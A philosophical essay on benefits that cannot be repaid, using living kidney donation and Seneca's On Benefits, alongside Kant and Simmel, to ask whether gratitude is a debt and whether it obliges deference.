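# Gratitude, gifts and benefits that can never be repaid

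## What an unrepayable benefit is

Gratitude is the fitting response to someone who has intentionally done us good. Philosophers have written about it since antiquity, anthropologists have studied how people give and return gifts, and psychologists have run experiments on how people react to help. People can usually return an everyday favour with something comparable, but some benefits can't be repaid this way. A swimmer whom a stranger has rescued from the sea, or a grown child whose parents spent twenty years raising them, may have nothing of equal worth to give back. It is then unclear what they owe instead, and whether the giver has gained some standing over them.

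A kidney from a living donor is a useful example because it is clear who gives what to whom. Suppose a woman gives one of her kidneys to a colleague whose own have failed. Such gifts are not rare. According to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026), a release by the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), American surgeons transplanted 6,521 kidneys from living donors in 2025, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting for a kidney. The operation does nothing for the woman's own health and carries a small risk of killing her. Massie (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, counted 36 deaths within 90 days among 164,593 American donors between 1993 and 2022. The death rate fell from about 3 in 10,000 in the first two decades to 0.9 in 10,000 in the third. The fall was statistically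 significant, although the last figure rests on only five deaths.

The woman is the giver and her colleague is the receiver. He receives a benefit from her, meaning a good that one agent gives another out of goodwill. A person can also get the same good without it being a benefit in this sense, and what he owes afterwards depends on how he got it.

A lender hands something over on the understanding that the borrower will return it or its equivalent, and she may demand it when it is due. A giver who has this in mind is lending, whatever words she uses. The philosopher McConnell (2023) argues that if a giver demands repayment, her gift had strings attached from the start, so one of the conditions for gratitude was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* sets out another view, that gratitude which was due at first may stop being due if the giver later asks for compensation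 or plays on the receiver's guilt to get her way. Custom can also produce something close to a loan without any agreement. Anthropologists use the term "gift exchange" for giving that is voluntary in form but carries obligations to give, to accept and to return. A free gift, by contrast, is given without expecting a return and does not produce one.

The woman may not sell her kidney under American law. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) forbids anyone to transfer a human organ for transplantation in return for "valuable consideration". The penalty is a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. In a sale, a buyer who has paid the price owes the seller nothing further. The same law exempts paired donation, in which two patients have willing but incompatible donors and each donor gives to the other's patient. The Department of Justice's *Legality of Alternative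 Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* also finds two related arrangements legal, in which an incompatible donor gives to a stranger so that the person she has in mind receives another donor's kidney or moves up a waiting list. The lawyers only had to decide whether these arrangements were purchases. It is harder to say whether the stranger owes the donor gratitude. He has every reason to be glad of what she did, but she may have meant only to help her husband, for example, and helped the stranger as a means of doing so.

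The kidney was also not something the receiver could claim. When a partner draws her share of a firm's profits, she receives what she is due as a part-owner, and nobody is being generous. Many philosophers hold that gratitude is never due for what the other person owed one anyway. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, calls this the Orthodox Thesis and offers counterexamples. In one, a trained rescuer in a small boat sees a swimmer struggling in a riptide and can save him without serious danger to herself. She owes him the rescue, and he could rightly resent her for staying in the boat, yet he surely owes her gratitude afterwards. Segal argues that certain duties, including those of rescue and aid, require a person to take another's ends as her own. Doing so shows goodwill, and gratitude is a response to goodwill. A defender of the thesis has to deny either the duty or the gratitude,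 and in the riptide case both denials look implausible. A benefit is therefore harder to distinguish from a fulfilled right than from a sale. This dispute doesn't affect the kidney, since hardly anyone thinks that a patient has a claim on a colleague's organs.

### Being grateful to someone and being glad that something happened

Suppose instead that the man's own kidneys had unexpectedly recovered. He might well say he was grateful, but being grateful *to* someone for doing something involves a receiver, a giver and an act, while being grateful *that* something is so involves only a person and a welcome fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a growing consensus that the second attitude is appreciation, which is gladness that something good has happened and needs no giver. Manela (2018), in *The Virtue of Gratitude and Its Associated Vices*, illustrates the difference with a driver who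 speeds past a police officer. If the officer was distracted, he can only be glad to have escaped a ticket, but if she let him go out of kindness, he can be grateful to her. He is equally well off either way. Gratitude adds a concern for how the officer fares, whereas someone glad of fine weather on his wedding day has no such concern for the weather.

Philosophers usually set several conditions for gratitude in this stricter sense, and they dispute nearly all of them. One condition is that the giver must be an agent. Some writers defend gratitude to a mountain or an ecosystem, arguing that it has given people goods they did not deserve. Manela and others answer that this is appreciation rather than gratitude. Hunt (2021), in *Gratitude Is Only Fittingly Targeted Towards Agents*, lists eleven features that tend to make gratitude fitting. He holds that no single one is strictly necessary,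 but ten of them presuppose that the giver is an agent. On his account, gratitude to a blackberry bush for its fruit is unfitting overall, though less so than gratitude to a bush that bears only thorns.

The giver must also have intended to benefit the receiver. A good result she produced by accident, or while trying to harm somebody else, calls for appreciation at most. Some philosophers argue that nobody can intend to benefit a child by creating it, because before then there was no one to make better off. On that view, children may owe their parents gratitude for bringing them up, but not for their existence.

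The intention must come from goodwill. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, even held that the benefit itself lies in the giver's will rather than in the thing given. Manela imagines a mentor who gives a student her time only because she fears for her tenure. The student has gained and can be glad of it, but he has no one to be grateful to. Most writers allow the giver to have mixed motives, as most givers do.

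It is less clear that the giver must lose or risk something. The kidney donor plainly does, but the requirement would seem to rule out gratitude to an omnipotent god, who loses little or nothing by giving. One reply is that even such a god gives something up, because in favouring one person he passes over another. That seems weak, since an omnipotent giver could presumably have favoured both. Hunt counts the giver's loss among the less important features. A man who dismisses a loan from a rich woman because it cost her nothing has noticed something relevant, but he still owes her gratitude for her help and goodwill.

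A person who is forced to accept a benefit seems to owe nothing for it, unless they were unconscious or confused and would otherwise have wanted it. Some philosophers add that the receiver must not object to the particular giver. If a student would let anyone except his once-abusive father pay his tuition, they conclude that he owes his father no gratitude for paying it. Others think he does, especially if he accepts the money. A patient whose estranged brother offers him a kidney is in a similar position, but with much more at stake.

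When the conditions hold, a full grateful response has four parts on the Stanford Encyclopedia's account: belief, feeling, acknowledgement and readiness to act. The man with the new kidney believes that his colleague acted out of goodwill, has some idea how much of it she showed, and does not forget. He is pleased when things go well for her and sorry when they go badly, so if the operation ruins her health, his gratitude will consist largely of distress. He thanks her, though Manela does not count thanks as a separate part, reasoning that someone with the right beliefs, feelings and readiness would hardly fail to give them. He is ready, for her sake rather than for his reputation, to help her if she is in trouble, to go out of his way not to harm her, and to look after what she gave him. Eskens (2025) argues in *Moral Gratitude* that people other than the receiver can fittingly be grateful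 too, which would include his wife and children.

Nothing in this list is a return of equal worth. Some philosophers hold that a grateful person avoids returning a favour too soon or too exactly, because the giver may see the return as payment and so as a refusal of the gift. Indebtedness, by contrast, is the sense of being obliged to make a return. It is often unpleasant, as some transplant recipients report, and a person can feel it with or without gratitude.

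### Why a return may be impossible

An unrepayable benefit is one for which the receiver cannot give anything of equal worth in return. This inability can have several quite different causes, some of them temporary.

Sometimes a benefit is too large for the recipient's means. If a stranger pays for a penniless student to go through medical school, the student cannot repay the money at twenty but could perhaps do so at fifty.

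Growing rich would not help the man with the kidney repay his colleague, because she gave him health and probably years of life, and nothing he could buy her is of that kind. He could repay her only if some misfortune left her with a similar need. In the same way, a man whose life a stranger once saved could repay her by saving hers if he found her drowning.

In other cases the receiver has plenty to offer, but the giver has no use for it. If a billionaire once paid a tenant's rent, the tenant may later prosper and still have nothing to offer that the billionaire lacks. A human giver may lose their fortune and come to need what the receiver has, whereas an omnipotent god never will. A giver who needs nothing can still lose something by giving. The kidney donor may have everything she wants, but she has still undergone surgery and given up an organ.

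A benefit can also be unrepayable because the giver is out of reach. American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, and 21,052 of them came from dead donors, according to UNOS. A recipient can honour a dead donor's memory or do something for her family, but she cannot enjoy anything he gives in return. A living donor who has stayed anonymous may be out of reach only for now, since she might one day make herself known.

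According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held in his *Lectures on Ethics* that a receiver can never fully discharge a duty of gratitude, because whatever he does in return is a reaction to what the giver did unprompted. Only she has the honour of having acted first, and nothing later can change that. This reasoning doesn't depend on the size or kind of the benefit, so it applies to a cup of coffee as much as to a kidney. The encyclopedia includes a counterexample in which a man helps a stranger and learns only afterwards that she had helped him long ago, so his goodwill was as unprompted as hers. But this works only because he did not know about her help. For anyone who sets out to repay a giver, the imbalance remains. Kant himself seems to have softened his view of what the imbalance means. In the later *Doctrine of Virtue*, he treated the shame of receiving as natural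 but without rational justification.

### From debt to deference

Cases of this sort can support a severe conclusion about what receivers owe. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Accepting a benefit puts the receiver in debt to the giver.
2. Only a return of equal worth discharges the debt.
3. Some benefits admit of no return of equal worth.
4. Whoever cannot discharge a debt stands below the creditor.
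5. Whoever stands below another person owes that person deference.

If all five are true, the man with the kidney must let his colleague's wishes guide him in matters where he would otherwise please himself. In the fourth step, standing below someone means having lower rank, and rank is a recognised standing of one person or group above another. Having lower rank is more than being worse off. It also differs from domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if she uses that power kindly or never uses it. A very capable AI makes the argument more important because, if it meets the conditions for being a giver, it might do a great deal of good to very many people while needing almost nothing they could give back.

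The third step is the best supported of the five, but its support depends on what prevents repayment. If the obstacle is the receiver's poverty or the giver's wealth, the debt may be temporary, and so may the deference. If the obstacle is that the giver acted first, the argument applies too widely. Every small favour would then leave a debt that nobody could discharge, and two friends who had each taken the lead in helping the other, on different occasions, would each stand below the other. The opening steps are weak for a different reason. They describe the receiver's position in terms of lending, although a giver, unlike a lender, keeps no right to get anything back. A defender of these steps needs a sense of "debt" in which a person can owe a return that nobody may demand, and must then explain why failing to make that return should lower the person's rank.

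## Seneca on repaying a benefit with goodwill

Seneca rejected the second step of this argument, that only a return of equal worth discharges the debt, but he did not dispute the third. In one passage he asks whether a man must repay the life he owes, and answers that nobody can repay the greatest benefits. But he denied that the receiver has therefore failed the giver. The publisher of a modern translation of Seneca's *On Benefits* dates the treatise to between 56 and 64 CE and describes it as the only complete work on gift exchange to survive from antiquity. Scholars cite it by book and chapter, so II.31 is chapter 31 of Book II.

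In John Basore's translation in *Seneca's Essays Volume III*, Seneca begins his case at I.5 by asking what a receiver owes. One man says he owes money, another a consulship, another the governorship of a province. Seneca replies that these are only the marks of a benefit, and that the benefit itself is the giver's goodwill. Suppose a man rescues his friend from pirates, and a different enemy then throws the friend into prison. The friend can no longer enjoy the benefit, but he still has it, because nothing can undo the rescue. At I.6 Seneca defines a benefit as the act of a well-wisher who gives joy, takes joy in giving it, and acts of his own accord.

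One of Seneca's reasons for this definition depends on Stoic ethics. The Stoics held that money, office and health are in themselves neither good nor bad. A benefit is plainly good, so it can't consist in any of these. Few people who aren't Stoics will accept this, and a man who has just come off dialysis will probably say that health is good. Seneca's argument at I.7 doesn't need that premise. If benefits consisted in things, a bigger gift would always be a bigger benefit, yet people often feel that they owe more to a poor man who gave a little gladly than to a rich man who gave a lot after delays and grumbling. That is true, but it shows only that the giver's intention counts, and the object may count too. A woman who gladly gives a kidney has surely done more than one who gladly drives the patient to hospital. Seneca could say that the kidney shows more goodwill because she gives up more,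 but then he would be using the size of the gift to measure goodwill.

Seneca concludes from this definition that whoever receives a benefit gladly has already returned it, which he calls a paradox of his school. His argument, at II.31, starts from the giver's purpose, which is to be of service and to give pleasure. If the receiver responds with joy, the giver has what she wanted. If she also wanted something else, such as a later favour, she was bargaining, and there was no benefit to return. So the receiver of a real benefit can give the giver all she sought just by accepting it gladly. Seneca adds that gratitude, like other virtues, is complete in the mind even when circumstances prevent a person from acting on it.

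This argument shows at most that the giver lacks nothing, and the receiver might still owe her something. Its account of the giver's purpose is also doubtful. The kidney donor presumably wanted her colleague to live. If the operation succeeds, she has what she wanted even if he never thinks of her again, but nobody would say that he repaid her by recovering. Seneca avoids this result only by counting the receiver's gladness among every giver's aims. That seems right for a birthday present but is less convincing for a rescue at sea, where the rescuer may want the swimmer safe and not much mind whether he is pleased.

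A better argument against the second step comes in Book III, where Seneca discusses why almost no state lets givers sue the ungrateful (Macedonia is the one exception he knows of). A judge would have to decide how much the receiver owed, and Seneca doubts that any judge could. He compares the gift of a fertile estate with a loaf of bread in a famine. He also imagines two men arguing over who has done more for the other. One says he gave the other a house, and the other replies that he warned the first man his own house was about to fall on him. One gave a fortune, and the other gave a plank in a shipwreck. Even the same sum is a different benefit from a rich man than from someone who had to borrow it. If benefits have no common scale, then "a return of equal worth" has no definite meaning for many of them, and the second step imposes a condition that receivers could seldom know they had met.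 A defender of the step could require only rough equality, since most people would agree that a lift to the airport doesn't match a kidney, but rough equality is a vague basis for something as definite as lower rank.

Seneca also thought that a right to sue would turn every benefit into a loan. First Things' *Seneca and Roman Society* summarises the work of the historian Miriam Griffin, who finds that the treatise repeatedly contrasts a creditor with a giver, who should keep no record and set no date. In Letter 81, Seneca supports this contrast with ordinary Latin usage. Romans spoke of "returning" a favour, which implies bringing it back of one's own accord, rather than "paying it back", which suited debtors whose creditors were pressing them.

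### Whether two returns are one too many

Seneca notes at II.34 that people use the word "benefit" for both the kind act and the money or house given. At II.35 he concludes that glad acceptance repays the act at once, but that "we still owe an object" in return for the object received.

Seneca explains this with a game of catch, an illustration he took from Chrysippus, an earlier Stoic. At II.17 he applies it to givers. When the ball falls, either the thrower or the catcher is at fault. A good player throws hard to a skilled partner, but with a beginner he plays gently and almost guides the ball into his hand. In the same way, a giver should fit the benefit to the recipient. Some givers prefer benefits too great for anyone to return. Seneca compares them to a spiteful player who throws to make his partner miss, which spoils the game because it depends on both players cooperating.

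At II.32 an imagined critic uses the ball game comparison against Seneca, arguing that catching is only half of the game. A receiver who merely accepts has therefore done only half of his duty, according to the critic. Seneca first replies that success at ball depends on the body, whereas gratitude depends on the mind. He then says that a man who caught well is no worse a player if something beyond his control stopped him from throwing the ball back. He admits that the game itself is still incomplete, because another object is due in return for the one received.

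That admission seems to restore the second step. If an object is still due, and the man with the kidney can never supply one of equal worth, he still has an outstanding debt, whatever goodwill he feels. Seneca returns to the difficulty in the last book of *De Beneficiis*. He imagines a man who borrows money to ransom the giver from pirates, crosses a winter sea, searches the wilderness for the pirates' camp, and finds that somebody else has already paid. At VII.16 he concludes that the giver should say "I have received" and the receiver "I still owe". *Seneca's De Beneficiis, Book One* (Zeyl, 1974) calls this an altruistic attitude. Seneca's reason is more practical. If receivers could excuse themselves by saying that they had done all they could, the ungrateful would say it too. He adds that the early Romans took no excuses from debtors, even those who had lost the money in a fire or a robbery,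 because they thought it better for a few to suffer unfairly than for everyone to look for a way out.

The verdict that the debt is both paid and unpaid makes better sense as a pair of rules about conduct than as a description of a single debt, which cannot be both. The giver is to drop any claim, and the receiver is to keep looking for a chance to help. After glad acceptance, then, only a readiness to act remains, and a person can have that in full even if the chance never comes. Graver (2023) describes a similar division in the treatise, which defines favours strictly by intent but also has to deal with the different obligations that enacted benefits impose. At VI.42 Seneca tells Liberalis, the friend to whom he addressed the work, that he may stay in debt for good, provided that he is "openly in debt, gladly in debt". Philosophers still dispute whether "debt" is the right word for this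 condition. But Seneca can consistently ask for a later return as well as glad acceptance if the receiver need only look for an occasion and does not fail by never finding one.

Seneca doesn't always keep to this reading. At I.2 he says that a giver who keeps accounts has made a loan, yet at I.4 he says that a receiver never catches up with a favour unless he outstrips it. In Letter 81 he calls a man ungrateful for repaying a benefit without interest. These remarks are meant to spur receivers on, but anyone who took them literally would have to return more than he received, which is worse than what the second step requires.

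### Unequal givers and receivers

Liberalis was fond of the saying that it is disgraceful to be beaten in a contest of benefits. If he was right, a person who receives more than he can return stands below the giver, which is the fourth step of the argument. In Book V of *On Benefits* Seneca answers that nobody loses such a contest while he still wants to repay. The Spartans, he says, kept their young men out of boxing and all-in fighting because the loser in those sports had to admit defeat. A runner who comes second was slower but did not surrender. A receiver with little to give is in the runner's position, equal to the giver in intention and behind him only in fortune.

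Alexander the Great used to boast that no one had ever outdone him in benefits. Seneca replies that Diogenes the Cynic, who owned almost nothing, outdid him on the day they met, because Diogenes could refuse more than Alexander could give. This answers the boast well, since it shows that the man with more to give isn't necessarily the greater man. It is less helpful to people who receive benefits, because Diogenes accepted nothing and so never had to live with a benefit he couldn't return. A patient whose kidneys have failed can't dismiss the offer of a new one as Diogenes dismissed gold.

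Socrates also refused when King Archelaus of Macedon invited him to court, saying he would be sorry to go to a man whose benefits he could not adequately return. Seneca doesn't believe him. Socrates could have repaid the king by teaching him how to rule, or to despise gold, a lesson worth more than gold. He could also have explained eclipses to the king, who was so ignorant of them that when one occurred he shut up his palace and shaved his son's head as if in mourning. At V.6 Seneca concludes that Socrates was joking to avoid giving offence, and really refused because he would not willingly become a slave. But the danger of being dominated by a king has nothing to do with failing to repay him. A king could punish a guest for speaking freely, however much the guest had done for him and whatever goodwill the guest felt.

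At III.18 Seneca asks whether a slave can confer a benefit on his master. Hecaton, another Stoic, had reported a classification on which only strangers give benefits, because a stranger could have done nothing without being blamed. Relatives perform duties and slaves perform services. Seneca objects that if being under someone's authority ruled out giving him a benefit, no soldier could give one to his general and no subject to his king. The opponent then says that a benefit is something the giver could have withheld, and a slave has no right to withhold anything. Seneca accepts this test and argues that slaves often pass it. No law requires a slave to die for his master or to keep his secrets under torture. Whatever a slave does beyond his orders and out of affection is a benefit, and at III.22 Seneca says that the master receives it as one human being from another.

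Seneca's examples make the fourth step look odd. During the siege of Grumentum, two slaves deserted to the enemy. When the city fell, they ran to their old house and drove their mistress out, telling everyone they met that she had been cruel and that they were taking her to her death. They hid her outside the walls until the killing was over, then put themselves back in her power. If owing an unrepayable benefit lowered a person's rank, she would have stood below two people she still owned, because she owed them her life. She freed them on the spot, which was right, but only her own decision obliged her to. Her debt did not lower her rank, since rank in Rome depended on law and force. Seneca uses the story to teach masters to respect slaves as givers, but not to argue against owning slaves.

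Seneca thinks that if slaves can benefit their masters, it should be easier to admit that children can give their parents more than they received. The objection, at III.29, is that a father supplied whatever his son gives him, since the son would not exist without him. Seneca answers that great things often outgrow their sources. The Rhine is small where it rises, and nobody credits a child's nurse with everything the grown man does, though he would have died without her milk. By the same reasoning, the credit would also pass to the father's own father, and so on back to ancestors whose names nobody knows. Seneca adds that life alone is a modest gift, since flies and worms have it too. A son who saves his father from death gives life to someone who knows what it is and fears losing it, whereas the father gave it to someone who did not yet exist and so could not need it. Seneca cites Scipio,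 who as a boy rode into the middle of a battle to rescue his father, and later defended him in court and made him rich.

Much of Seneca's argument compares a great deal of help from the son with very little from the father. Twenty years of meals, teaching and worry are harder to outweigh than begetting, and Seneca deals with them quickly, saying that a father whose son supports him also has the joy of receiving that support from his son. He claims only that a son can give more than he received, and that claim is sound. The speech he gives to the ideal son at III.38 is more interesting for the question of deference. This son has obeyed his parents even when they were unjust and harsh, and has been stubborn only in his resolve not to let them outdo him in benefits. Seneca sees no conflict between obeying parents and hoping to give them more than they gave. On the account at III.11, parents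 have authority because the young need control and because people needed encouragement to take on the risks of raising them. Nothing in that account makes a child's obedience something he owes for a benefit he can't repay.

### Repaying someone who needs nothing

Seneca uses the gods in Book IV to show that a benefit is possible without any hope of return. They need nothing, so they are the purest case of unequal giving. If self-interest were the only reason to give, they would give nothing, yet they provide harvests, rivers, metals and breath. Seneca knew that Epicurus held that the gods take no interest in human affairs. His reply, that people everywhere would not pray to gods who never helped, won't persuade many readers now. Other parts of the discussion don't depend on the theology. An opponent says that the sun and moon, which Seneca counted as gods, can't help moving and so deserve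 no thanks. Seneca answers at VI.21 that being compelled by someone else is different from having a will so fixed that one could not want to do otherwise. A good man is unable to stop doing good, and this makes his help more willing.

At VII.15 Seneca argues from gratitude to the gods to gratitude to human givers. Everyone agrees that people can be grateful to the gods, though they can offer them nothing except goodwill. Goodwill alone must therefore be able to count as gratitude, so it should also count towards a human giver when the receiver really has nothing else to offer. An atheist can still accept that if there were such gods, nobody would call a worshipper ungrateful for failing to enrich them. The argument does not excuse a receiver who could do more but doesn't.

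We can usually do more for human givers, even rich and secure ones. At VI.29 Seneca suggests loyal advice, regular company, conversation that pleases without flattery, and a willingness to hear confidences. Above all, a person who has everything lacks somebody to tell him the truth. When Xerxes planned to invade Greece, his courtiers said that the Greeks would run away at the news. Only the Spartan Demaratus warned him that his army was too big to control and that three hundred men would hold it up at a mountain pass. After the defeat Xerxes thanked him and let him choose his reward. The emperor Augustus made his daughter's scandals public in a rage, then regretted it and used to say that it would never have happened if Agrippa or Maecenas had been alive. Seneca remarks that Augustus could replace a lost legion or a burnt building but never replaced those two men. He doubts that they had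 told Augustus the truth either, because kings like to praise the honesty of people who can no longer be honest with them.

Candour is a stronger reply to the second step than glad acceptance, because it is useful to the giver, while glad acceptance only pleases him. It also addresses one reason benefits can't be repaid, which is that the giver has no use for what the receiver has. A powerful person is short of honest advice because the more people depend on his favour, the fewer of them will contradict him. But the receiver can't complete this return alone, since the giver may ignore the advice, as Xerxes did when it could have helped him. Receivers who depend on a giver also have the strongest reasons to flatter him, and Demaratus might have been punished for his frankness if the invasion had gone well. Nor can candour repay an omniscient god, who would learn nothing from it.

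Some receivers try to escape their obligation by praying that the giver will fall into trouble, so that they can come to the rescue. Seneca attacks them from VI.25 to VI.41. He compares them to lovers who wish their mistress poor or exiled so that she will need them, and to a ship's pilot who prays for a storm to show his skill in. They may say that the prayer does no harm because it asks for the rescue as well as the danger. Seneca answers that the harm comes first, and that it is wicked to push a man under water in order to pull him out. Nobody would call Aeneas a good son for carrying his father out of burning Troy if he had wished the city to burn so that he could do it. At VI.27 Seneca adds that such a receiver also wants to reverse the ranks and have the giver at his feet. A grateful receiver would pray that the giver may always be able to help others and never need help himself.

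Seneca is criticizing a vice, but his point also counts against the second step. If the man who received the kidney had to make an equal return, he would have a reason to hope that his colleague's health failed too. Gratitude includes wanting her to stay well, so it can't also require a return that depends on her falling ill. A defender of the second step might reply that someone can have a duty without wishing for the chance to perform it, as a soldier can have a duty to fight and still hope for peace. But the soldier hasn't failed in his duty if peace lasts, while the second step implies that the man is in default for as long as his colleague is healthy. In Letter 81 Seneca says that a man who thinks it shameful not to repay can come to wish that the person he should repay were dead. Thomas Hobbes also described this hatred of givers.

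### Cheap gratitude, powerful givers and the choice of whom to owe

One possible objection is that goodwill is too easy to give to count as a return. Seneca himself says at II.30 that even a miser and a lazy man can give it. Goodwill is also easy to fake. Augustus had pardoned Furnius's father for siding with Antony, and at II.25 Seneca recounts with approval how Furnius told the emperor that he had done him one injury, by forcing him to live and die without being able to express his gratitude. Seneca observes that nothing did more to win Augustus over and make further favours easy to obtain. Furnius may have meant every word, but a man who only wanted further favours would have said the same thing.

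The best answer is in Letter 81, where Seneca says that anyone who wants to return a favour must be ready to face exile, poverty, bloodshed and even the loss of his good name for it. He may never have to, but someone who would abandon the giver at the first sign of trouble never had this kind of goodwill, whatever he felt at the time. The sincere and the insincere may look alike for years, and the receiver may be wrong about himself. Seneca can tolerate this uncertainty more easily than a court could. On his view nobody has the right to enforce gratitude, so nobody needs proof of it, and a giver who insists on proof has started to treat the benefit as a loan. The objection does weaken the claim that accepting a benefit gladly repays it immediately, because a moment's gladness is weak evidence of what a person would do in ten years.

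Powerful people may also find the doctrine comfortable. It tells receivers to bear their debts cheerfully, without hurrying to clear them, and describes them as equal to the giver in mind while he keeps everything else. Inwood (2009), in *Politics and paradox in Seneca's De beneficiis*, starts from the observation that ancient societies were strikingly hierarchical by modern Western standards, and Seneca himself was very rich and advised the emperor Nero. According to the Theopolis Institute, Griffin thinks Seneca was setting in order the old rules of exchange among aristocrats, whose equality was more or less fictional, at a time when one man ranked above them all. She also thinks he wanted the emperor to follow the same rules as everyone else.

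Seneca's rules are at least as strict for givers as for receivers, and his worst examples are rulers. At II.12 the emperor Caligula spares an elderly senator and then puts out his left foot for the old man to kiss, which for Seneca turned the benefit into an injury. At II.20 he says that Julius Caesar gave Brutus no benefit by sparing him, because a man who merely refrains from killing has not given life. Brutus could therefore accept his life without looking on Caesar as a father. On this view, owing a ruler a benefit does not lower a person's rank, so a ruler who took these passages seriously could not use his gifts to claim deference. He would still hold all his power, though, and in the same chapter Seneca criticises Brutus for killing Caesar and says that a state does best under a just king.

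At II.18 Seneca advises more care in choosing a giver than a moneylender, which is puzzling because, if glad acceptance repays a benefit, it should hardly matter who the giver is. The bond with a giver lasts even after a return, whereas a borrower is free once he has repaid the loan. Seneca calls it torture to be under an obligation to someone one objects to. At II.21 he considers a prisoner whose ransom is offered by a man who lives disgustingly. Seneca says he would take the money as a loan, repay it, and save the man from danger if he ever could, but would not be his friend. In the same chapter he praises Julius Graecinus, who refused a large contribution towards the cost of public games because he despised the sender.

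Seneca's advice to be careful about whose gifts we accept is consistent with his doctrine if what a receiver owes is goodwill. A person can repay money to someone he loathes, but he can't make himself feel affection out of duty. Seneca is recommending care about entering a friendship, and he would recommend it for small gifts as well as large ones. The advice helps only people who can refuse. Seneca says, mainly about tyrants and pirates, that no one incurs an obligation by accepting what he had no power to refuse. At VI.24, however, he says that the greatest benefits are those parents give to children who are unaware or unwilling, such as the infant who cries while they tend its body. He never explains why a child should owe for these benefits when a tyrant's captive owes nothing. The most likely difference is that parents act for the child's good, but a tyrant may also act for his captive's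 good, and neither the child nor the captive could refuse.

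## Whether gratitude is a debt

Seneca denied that a giver may collect what a receiver owes, but he still called it a "debt". The argument from debt to deference starts from the claim that accepting a benefit puts the receiver in debt. Ordinary English supports this claim, since people talk of owing a friend a favour and repaying a kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the metaphor back several centuries, and philosophers still use it. Agnes Callard's chapter in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude* (edited by Roberts and Telech, 2019) is titled "Debts of Gratitude".

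The blame people attach to ingratitude also seems to support the step. Hume called ingratitude the most horrid and unnatural of crimes. Kant grouped it with envy and malice as the essence of vileness, and Seneca ranked ingrates below thieves and adulterers. People seldom condemn a lack of generosity this harshly, so the ingrate appears to have withheld something he owed.

Neither consideration is very strong. People also say they owe themselves a holiday, and nobody takes this to be a debt. And people blame an ingrate for his attitude, which wouldn't matter in a debtor. A borrower who loathes his bank but pays on time has met his obligation. If the man with the new kidney sent his colleague a cheque every year but hoped she would fall ill, he would still be an ingrate. As Roberts and Telech point out, a person can repay money whatever his attitude to the creditor, but gratitude consists partly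 in wanting to return a kindness for its own sake.

### Kant and Simmel on the giver who acted first

Kant's point that only the giver can have acted first is a more serious argument for a debt. Mumbrú Mora (2025), in *The Systematic Significance Of Gratitude In Kant's Practical Philosophy*, quotes a student's notes of Kant's lectures, in which Kant says that a receiver who gives back fifty times what he got is still not quits, and that he makes even this return "merely to repay the benefit and discharge the debt". In the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:454–456 in the standard edition), Kant calls gratitude a "sacred duty", meaning one that no act can completely discharge. He says the least a grateful person should do is render equal services to the giver, or to other people if the giver is dead, but the obligation remains even after that.

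The German sociologist Georg Simmel made a similar point in 1908, in an essay on faithfulness and gratitude. He wrote that the first gift is free in a way that no return gift can be, because whoever gives something in return is already morally obliged to do so.

Both arguments assume what the first step is supposed to establish. For Simmel, the return gift is unfree because the receiver is obliged to give it, and for Kant, it falls short because the receiver gives it to clear a debt. But if the man who received the kidney drives his colleague's mother to hospital because he has grown fond of the family, he isn't repaying a debt. His fondness may have begun with what his colleague did for him, so it is still in some sense a reaction, but most affection begins as a reaction to somebody, and nobody thinks the person who loved second owes a debt.

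Kant is right that the receiver can never take from the giver the distinction of having acted first, but it is doubtful that anyone could *owe* such a thing. The second party to climb a mountain may well admire the first, but they don't owe the first party anything for having got there earlier. Payment normally reduces a debt. If fifty returned favours leave this one as large as it was, then either it is infinite, which is absurd when the benefit was a cup of coffee, or it isn't a debt. Kant also gives a better description when he says that gratitude consists in honouring a person for a benefit, since someone can honour another person for life without ever falling behind.

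Mumbrú Mora defends the idea of a permanent debt by contrasting givers with creditors, much as Seneca did. On this view, giver and recipient share a lasting bond in which each recognises the other as a member of the same moral community. This makes the permanence harmless, but it also makes the word "debt" hard to justify, because two people can share such a bond without either owing the other anything. Kant himself classified gratitude as a duty of love, not as a duty that others may enforce. Duties of love require a person to adopt certain ends but leave some room to decide how to pursue them.

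### What a creditor can do and a giver cannot

According to Davey's *Debt* (2024), anthropologists generally understand debt as a relation between a debtor and a creditor, often with third parties who oversee repayment. A creditor can name the sum and the date, insist on both, and go to a court or a village elder if the debtor doesn't pay. The kidney donor can do none of this. The historian of manners Margaret Visser, quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *Gift and obligation* (2012), says that in modern Western culture even the giver's wishes about the gift don't bind the receiver. A receiver who respects those wishes shows virtue, but the giver has no right to demand it.

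Some philosophers turn this into an argument against any obligation of gratitude. If one person owes another something, they say, the other has a right to it and may demand it. But givers have no right to demand a return, so receivers have no obligation to make one.

Gratitude also differs from debt in timing and amount. A receiver usually has wide latitude over when to do something for the giver and what to do. Segal suggests this is because an act shows sincere gratitude partly by being done freely, and rigid rules would take that freedom away. Creditors also welcome early and exact payment. But if the man with the kidney looked up an economist's estimate of its value and transferred the money the week after his operation, his colleague would have every reason to be hurt. In Mumbrú Mora's account of Kant, a receiver who is obsessed with matching the benefit has failed to understand that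 the giver wanted nothing back. This is hard to reconcile with Kant's own demand for equal services, unless the fault is the obsession and not the matching.

The right amount of gratitude can also rise long after the benefit. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech 2026) describes Tim, whose aunt Ida gives him a flute when he is eleven. He thanks her and forgets about it, but takes it up at seventeen, and by his mid-thirties he is a famous flautist who thinks of music as his calling. He is now far more grateful to Ida than he was at eleven, although he has learned of no further goodwill on her part. Telech argues that the increase is fitting because Tim's career falls within what Ida hoped for when she chose the flute. Presumably it would not be fitting if Tim had sold the flute and bought a winning lottery ticket with the money. A borrower's debt, by contrast, doesn't grow because he used the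 loan well. Ida also differs from an investor, to whom a defender of the debt model might compare her. An investor's stake rises with the value of the firm, but she can claim her share, whereas Ida has no claim to a share of Tim's earnings.

A case that Segal takes from Manela shows another difference between gratitude and debt. A woman once saved a man's life. Years later he is about to open a shop that would put hers out of business, and she asks him to open it somewhere else, where he expects to earn only slightly less. He agrees, out of gratitude. Segal argues that the man owed her this and that she now owes him gratitude for it. Creditors don't ordinarily owe gratitude to debtors who pay. If Segal is right, a grateful return is a benefit that calls for gratitude from the person who gave first.

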